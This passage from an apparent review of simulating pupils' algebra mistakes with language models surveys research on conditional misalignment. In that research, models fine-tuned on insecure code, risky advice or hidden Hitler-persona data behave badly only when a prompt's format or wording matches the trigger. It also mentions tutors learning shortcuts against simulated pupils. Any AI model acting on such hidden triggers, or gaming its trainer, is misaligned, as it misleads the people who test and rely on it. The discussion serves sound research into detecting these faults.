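Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning that the model behaves badly only when the prompt resembles the bad part of its training data. The test questions had nothing to do with programming. For GPT-4o, replacing most of the insecure code in the training data with conversations lowered the rate of bad behavior under the code format by less than three percentage points.

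Other reminders of programming brought the misalignment back, including a template for a web application and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The note had a weaker effect than the templates. The same thing happened in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, and with bad security advice in place of insecure code. With the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer "as if I'm a complete beginner", which few testers would think to try.

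The averages also hide different patterns on single questions. When GPT-4o was offered one wish, its rate of misaligned answers under the code format sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose. Other questions showed almost no misalignment up to some share and then a sudden rise. Peaks and troughs can appear by chance when you look through many results, but the researchers trained six models instead of three at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the confidence intervals for peak and trough did not overlap. A developer therefore can't assume that less bad data will improve every answer, even if it improves the average.

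### How much good does mixing still do?

A conditional fault is still better than one that appears everywhere. In an earlier experiment that Dubiński and colleagues cite, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt suggested programming. The mixed models gave misaligned answers less often both with and without that cue, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed from the ones above.

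The cue may also be rare in practice. Suppose that one request in twenty resembles code. With the mixture of 20% insecure code, GPT-4o's overall rate would be at most

$$0.05\times 22.3\%+0.95\times 0.4\%\approx 1.5\%$$

compared with about 22% for the model trained only on insecure code. In a programming assistant, of course, almost every request would carry the cue.

Good examples that came after the bad ones removed even more misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations. After 10,000, misalignment had nearly disappeared from the standard test. When the questions used the code format, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate on the standard test, while the original GPT-4o's rate was zero. With 100 answers to each of eight questions from three models, 0.41% is about ten answers. But the same pattern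 appeared in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 conversations, so the remaining misalignment is real enough to matter for a safety test, even though most of it had gone.

A developer who trains a model to simulate a pupil wants it to make a mistake only under certain conditions, and worries that it might learn the wrong ones. The mistake should also survive later training on ordinary conversations. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because Dubiński and colleagues report how the models answered general questions, but not whether they still wrote insecure code.

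### A repair that depended on length

In *An Emergent Mirage*, answer length explained most of the apparent cure and, more surprisingly, made the model seem immune to further bad training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it.

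The safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared. According to the abstract, the rapid cure mostly disappeared too, but one graph still shows the model recovering soon after the safe training began.

How length produced the effect is unclear. The questions were the same in both sets, so the model could not use them to determine which kind of answer to give. Perhaps it learned to write longer answers on every subject, and those answers tended to be more careful. If so, the general test questions measured a change in style that the researchers mistook for a change in the model's values.

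In the algebra data, a mistake can also change the length of a solution. A pupil who makes mistake M20 turns *Ax* = *B* into *x* = *B*, and so never has to divide or write a fraction. A model could learn from this to avoid fractions rather than to skip the division. Equations with whole-number solutions would show which habit the model had learned. On 4x = 12, a model that avoids fractions might divide correctly and get 3, while the pupil would answer 12.

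### Cues in the training of released models

All these researchers chose their training data to produce a problem, but Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for unintended boundaries in models that companies had already released. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from many separate datasets, or "chunks", each meant to teach one behaviour. The examples in a chunk often share a writing style or layout, and the model may learn to produce the behaviour in response to that style or layout.

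One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, often rejected correct sums. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it could answer no and then give 13 as the correct result. Murray and colleagues put another true sum to it in many different wordings, 20 times each:

| Question | Share of answers that were "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
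| Is two+5=7? | 65% |

Adding a pair of brackets, which makes no mathematical difference, reversed the answer every time. The researchers found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error. If they had tested only the version with brackets, they would have concluded that the model did not have this fault.

To trace habits like this to their source, Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. One of its mathematics datasets used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its questions, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers used a Python library for algebra, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell, because it often invented the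 library's output.

About 250 of the training questions credited someone with a thing they did not invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the aeroplane?", and the answers correctly rejected the claim. After training, the model also rejected true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding questions in the same form about true inventions, with correct answers, reduced these errors, and the models still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time. The unintended boundary had followed the form of the question, and the added examples, which shared that form but needed a different answer, moved it closer to the line between true and false claims.

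Larger models didn't reliably avoid such habits. Murray and colleagues tested three models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, trained on the same examples. All three had picked up the habits, the smallest most consistently. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading cues in 10% or 90% of the training data for several tasks, including mathematical reasoning. The models often, but not always, did worse when the cue was in 90% of the data.

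### What might an algebra model be looking at?

A model trained on M1 (adding instead of multiplying) may be using the bracket symbol itself as a cue. The designers' list applies M1 to T8, T9, T10 and T12, which seem to be the only types with brackets. A model that goes wrong whenever it sees a bracket would therefore get the same scores as one that goes wrong only when a number multiplies a bracket. For M2, where the pupil multiplies only the x term, T8 and T10 can be used to distinguish a response to any bracket from the intended error, because they have brackets but no x term inside them.

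The algebra studies by Sonkar and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues both used new test problems of the same 16 types as in training. Such problems test whether the model can handle different numbers, but they preserve any accidental link between a problem's type and its appearance. Neither study reports a test with rephrased or borderline problems, or with the instructions exchanged.

It would take little work to write problems that break these links. The following versions of 3x = 2(4x + 5) all have the correct solution −2, and M2 gives −1 where it applies:

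| Problem | What a pupil with M2 should answer | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 2(4x + 5) = 3x | −1 | the error depends on the side the bracket is on |
| 3x = (4x + 5)2 | −1 | the error depends on the number coming first |
| 3x = (8x + 10) | −2 | the bracket alone triggers an error |
| 3x = 2 × 4x + 2 × 5 | −2 | the error does not need a bracket |
| Three times a number is twice the sum of four times the number and five | −1 | the error depends on algebraic notation |

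The first version may be the most informative, because T9 and T12 always have the bracket on the right in the papers. Each version needs a few hundred equations with different numbers, and the untrained model must also be able to solve them. Otherwise a failure might only mean that the new layout is difficult for the model.

The effect of length should be tested separately, by comparing short equations with long ones, both among equations that contain the M2 step and among those that don't. If the error rate changes with length within each group, the model is using length at least in part. The test should vary the number of terms and the number of digits separately, since the model could be using either as a measure of length.

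On some borderline problems, the designers would first have to decide what the pupil should do. The equation 3x/2 = 4x + 5 has no bracket, but the natural first step is to multiply both sides by 2. A pupil who multiplies only the x term on the right gets 3x = 8x + 5, and so x = −1, exactly as with M2. Many teachers would call this the same misunderstanding, so a model that makes the mistake here may still be showing the intended misconception, even though the problem is outside the designers' list.

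The existing tests could already hide a misplaced boundary, because CA_NA is an average. M2 has 14 non-applicable types. A model that got every T8 problem wrong and everything else right would have

$$\mathrm{CA}_{NA}=\frac{13}{14}\approx 92.9\%$$

and would pass the 90% threshold, even though T8 is one of the types most at risk from M2. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on system prompts by testing each trained model under every prompt and laying out the results as a grid. For algebra, a grid with a row for each misconception and a column for each type would show at once where the damage was.

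### Does the instruction trigger the mistake?

The wording of the request is another possible cue, especially if the erroneous and correct solutions in the mixing experiment came with different instructions.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a model may respond more to the words of an instruction than to its meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life without naming him, together with 3,000 harmless examples, all under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with that prompt, and most never or rarely did with no system prompt. But they also gave that name at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs. When the models were trained with a different system prompt, only close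 paraphrases of it led them to give the name.

A tutor's ordinary language could therefore trigger a simulated pupil's mistake by accident. For example, "Remember to multiply both terms in the bracket" shares most of its words with a description of M2. To check for this, researchers could give the model the same equations with the training instruction, a paraphrase of it, an instruction to avoid the mistake, and no instruction. If the mistake depends on the instruction's wording rather than its meaning, paraphrasing the training instruction should make the mistake less common, but telling the model to avoid it should not.

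Hand-written tests can find only the cues that someone has thought of. Murray and colleagues automated the search for other cues with a program called SURF. It starts from a long list of features a prompt might have, such as formal vocabulary or a demand for a one-word answer. One language model writes prompts that combine up to five of these features, and a second scores the tested model's replies for the unwanted behaviour. The next round, typically 360 prompts, uses features from the highest-scoring prompts more often.

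Algebra would suit this method well. The features could include the letter used for the unknown, the order of the two sides and the form of the request. Scoring wouldn't need a language model, because a program can work out both the correct answer and the one M2 predicts. The search could look both for unaffected equations that the model gets wrong and for bracket equations that it unexpectedly gets right.

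## Has the model learned the misconception or only its examples?

A student model that has learned M2, where the pupil multiplies only the x term in a bracket, will pass tests on the 16 types of equation used in its training. A model that has learned only which line to write after equations laid out like 3x = 2(4x + 5) might pass them too. A simulated pupil should also make the M2 mistake when a word problem involves the same algebra, and should keep making it until a tutor addresses it. Neither algebra study tested these behaviours, so the evidence comes from other models and other kinds of training.

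### The same rule in a different problem

The 101 mal-rules in MALRULELIB come with 498 templates, each fixing the form of a problem and leaving the numbers open. About a quarter of the templates are word problems. For example, a pupil who believes that √(*a*² + *b*²) = *a* + *b* will evaluate √(*x*² + 25) at *x* = 8 as 13. In a word problem about walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, the same pupil can be expected to give the straight-line distance from the start as 11 blocks, when it is about 8.5.

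In the test where Chen and colleagues had models predict a pupil's next answer from one mistake, the next problem could also come from a different template with the same mal-rule. They tested nine models, of 4 to 120 billion parameters. Nobody had trained these models on the mal-rules, so they had to work out the pupil's rule from the prompt. The table gives their average accuracy:

| What the model saw | Same template | Different template | Drop |
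|---|---|---|---|
| the pupil's answer | 56.1% | 40.5% | 15.6 points |
| the answer and the working | 64.6% | 46.5% | 18.1 points |

Every model scored lower on a different template than on the same one, by 8 to 22 points. Including the pupil's working raised the scores of eight of the nine models on the different template by 3 to 14 points, while Qwen3-4B scored 4.5 points lower. But the working helped at least as much on the same template, so it did not make the models less dependent on the form of the problem.

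Some of the drop may come from the choice of problems. The same-template test covers all 101 mal-rules and gives more weight to those with many templates. The other test has 100 pairs for each of the 77 mal-rules with at least two templates. When asked for the correct answer, the models also solved only 65.7% of the problems, and a model that can't set up a word problem can't reproduce the pupil's mistake in it. On a familiar template, though, copying a mistake can be easier than solving the problem. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, predicted the pupil's answer 77.1% of the time and solved 65.0% of the problems.

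A student model doesn't have to infer its mal-rule from one example, so we can't predict its performance from these figures. It might still do badly on new templates, because all its erroneous examples are equations in one layout. If the distance account is right, training carries over less to problems that the model represents differently, and a word problem is probably further from 3x = 2(4x + 5) than any of the 16 types. The student model might then solve the word problem correctly.

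MALRULELIB generates both the correct answer and the mal-rule's answer to every problem, so it could be used to test whether a model has learned the misconception or only its examples. If the model gave the mal-rule's answer on a new template, that would suggest it had learned the rule. A correct answer would suggest that the mistake was tied to the template used in training. Any other answer would suggest that training had damaged the model or that the problem was too hard for it. Training on several templates and testing on one left out would then show whether more varied mistakes help the model learn the rule.

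### Does the mistake survive a tutor?

Do and colleagues prompted models to play pupils with misconceptions, but the models gave up their mistakes after almost any objection. Two changes to the prompt hardly helped. One told the model to consider whether the feedback related to how it had approached the problem, and the other made it explain its wrong answer first. Stronger models often gave a coherent explanation that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it at the teacher's next remark.

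In one case, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters played a pupil who had answered 13 to |x + 1| = −14. The teacher commented on a different mistake, splitting the absolute value into separate terms. The model replied that it had forgotten that an absolute value can't be negative, which nobody had mentioned, and correctly concluded that the equation has no solution.

Do and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the reactions they wanted. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the example replies. After the relevant comment the pupil corrects the answer, and after an irrelevant comment or a bare "wrong" the pupil defends it, keeps it or is confused. The scores below are on the scale from −1 to 1 described earlier:

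| Model | Problems | Score before | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MALRULELIB | 0.01 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3-4B | Eedi | 0.00 | 0.250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MALRULELIB | 0.14 | 0.447 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Eedi | 0.08 | 0.090 |

The gains were smaller on the Eedi questions, where the irrelevant comment addressed another misconception about the same question and was harder to distinguish from the relevant one. Models trained on one dataset also improved on the other, so they had learned more than the replies they were trained on.

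Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning helped further. The reward was 1 for switching after the relevant comment and −1 for not switching. After the other two kinds of feedback it was −½ for switching and ½ for not switching. Let *F_T*, *F_M* and *F_G* be the rates of switching after the relevant comment, the irrelevant one and the bare "wrong". If all three kinds are equally common, the average reward is

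$$\tfrac13(2F_T-1)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-F_M\right)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-F_G\right)=\tfrac23\left[F_T-\tfrac12(F_M+F_G)\right]$$

which is two thirds of the score. In three of the four settings, the models switched more often after the relevant comment and no more often after the irrelevant one.

The researchers decided how a faithful pupil should react without comparing those reactions with real pupils'. Some pupils do find their own mistake when a teacher says only that the answer is wrong, and others switch to a different wrong answer, which the training replies never do. Because the prompt always supplied the pupil's wrong answer, the training taught the models how to respond to a tutor but not how to make the mistake.

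Liu and colleagues' mixed-data student model has the opposite gap. It can make the mistake, but its training examples are solved equations with no tutor. It might repeat the M2 answer whatever a tutor says, or it might switch at the first objection, since it may still solve bracket equations correctly when asked to. Either way, the three rates would be equal and the model would score zero, so a test should report the rates as well as the score.

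Another useful test would be to see how the model solves the next equation after a comment about M2. A pupil who has understood the comment should solve 6x = 2(4x + 5) and get −5, whereas M2 gives −2.5.

### Longer conversations and real pupils

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied 130 conversations between human teachers and language models prompted to act as pupils. Each prompt described what the pupil knew and got wrong. In the conversations about subtraction, 66.9% of the departures from this profile were cases where the pupil showed knowledge or methods it should not have had. The study selected conversations with at least one departure, so it doesn't show how common departures are.

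The researchers also replayed some of these moments. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the subtraction pupil, departed from its profile again in 61.7% of trials when given only the teacher's question, and in 70.0% to 90.0% when also given some version of the conversation. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they chose moments where this model had already failed in conversation, but most of the other models showed the same pattern. Setting GPT-5.5 to reason more made it slightly worse in conversation.

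*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the conflict between a capable model and the pupil it plays the "competence paradox". It recommends specifying exactly what the pupil knows, but does not test this experimentally. Xu and colleagues' prompts already included a profile of this sort, and the models still departed from it.

Another option is to train the model on real pupils' records. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on real mathematics tutoring dialogues produced much better simulations than prompting, though they were still limited. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first trained Qwen3-4B on the pooled mathematics records of 200 pupils, then made a separate version for each of 15 other pupils using about 150 of that pupil's records. These versions chose the same multiple-choice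 option as the pupil 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a prompted GPT-5.4.

Yang and colleagues' models moved to the correct answer 91.8% of the time after a tutor's explanation, compared with 71.0% for GPT-5.4. The test counts this as success even if the real pupil would have stayed confused. It also included no irrelevant comments, so a model that moves to the correct answer after any remark would score very well.

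### Other ways to produce a mistake

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Imperfection*, object to any training on mistakes. Citing the algebra study by Sonkar and colleagues, they argue that it "risks embedding incorrect knowledge". The error-only runs support this objection, but the recovery with correct examples answers much of it. Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with a model trained on both errors and correct examples.

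Their own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A language model uses 40 of a student's past programming exercises to build a graph of concepts and record how well the student has mastered each one. For a new exercise, it looks up the relevant concepts and predicts what the student will do. It then writes a program to match the prediction and revises the program up to three times. The prediction confines the error because the program should contain a mistake only where the student's record suggests one.

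In tests on 15 students, this method with GPT-4o was 94% accurate at predicting whether a student would succeed. Simpler methods were at most 47% accurate, which is worse than tossing a coin. With three other models, the new method was only 56% to 65% accurate, so the GPT-4o result may not hold for other models. Human raters gave the finished GPT-4o programs 3.75 out of 5, against 3.70 for the runner-up. The runner-up used the same predictions, so the ratings are weak evidence about the graph, and they suggest that the revisions added little.

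MISTAKE, Ross and Andreas's method, uses a description of the misconception in the prompt to confine the error. The description does so only weakly, since Llama-3.1-8B reached 44.4% after training, not far above the 33% it would get by picking one of the three wrong options at random.

The method checks that the misconception leads back to the same wrong answer. This check was more useful for selecting mistakes than for teaching them. When Llama wrote wrong options for multiple-choice questions, filtering raised the share that matched options written by teachers from 22.6% to 37.1%. For GPT-4.1, without any training, filtering raised the share from 44.7% to 49.0%.

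A third approach confines the error by giving the model the start of a wrong solution. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with word problems and told models to continue without correcting anything. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the intended wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct one 70.4% of the time. The best prompted model reached the wrong answer 61.7% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 2,220 such solutions reached the wrong answer 70.2% of the time and the correct one 4.6% of the time.

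That low rate of corrections may partly reflect weaker mathematical ability. Ikram and colleagues don't report a score for the same model without fine-tuning, or whether the fine-tuned model can still solve problems correctly. GPT-3.5 simulated the "pupils" in the dataset, so the model learned to continue another model's mistakes.

Ikram and colleagues used the small model as a filter. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote up to 12 explanations for each wrong answer, 26,584 in all. Another model gave 67.3% of them the top mark for realism, but only 42.9% led the small model to the intended answer. 3,453 explanations remained after applying both filters and removing duplicates.

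Some of these still don't contain a real misconception. In one, the pupil correctly works out that a driver must average 90 miles per hour for the rest of a journey, then answers 60 because the driver had been going at 60. A model trained on this could learn to give a wrong answer after correct reasoning. The algebra program avoids the problem because it applies the wrong rule at a known step, and the wrong answer follows from that rule.

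### What can the mixed-data model be used for?

The mixed-data model suits research on how a trained error spreads. On present evidence it could also supply wrong solutions to equations of the 16 types, but MalAlgoLib already does this without mistakes and at almost no cost. An ordinary program could also run a diagnosis exercise in which trainee teachers set equations and study the answers, as BUGGY did for arithmetic in the 1970s.

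The model could also help check adaptive testing software within the 16 types, if it solved the unaffected equations when asked to answer *as the pupil*. The published scores don't make clear whether it does. Again, a program could do the same job.

A trained model would be worthwhile for freely worded problems and conversation, where a fixed program is of little use. Nobody has tested the model on either, so it isn't yet suitable for teachers practising feedback or for training an AI tutor. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a tutor trained against one simulated pupil can learn shortcuts that work only on that pupil. For example, if the pupil gives in to every objection, the tutor could learn to say only "try again".

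Yang and colleagues trained a chess tutor with a simulated player and had competitive players judge its comments. The judges found 90.5% of the comments free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before this training. However, the reward also penalised comments that misdescribed the board, and that penalty alone could explain the gain.

The obvious next experiment would add tutoring dialogues to the mixture of wrong and correct solutions. In some, the pupil would keep the M2 answer after an irrelevant comment, and in others the pupil would drop it after a relevant one and solve the next bracket equation correctly. Do and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to react this way, but they don't show whether it can do so while also learning the mistake.
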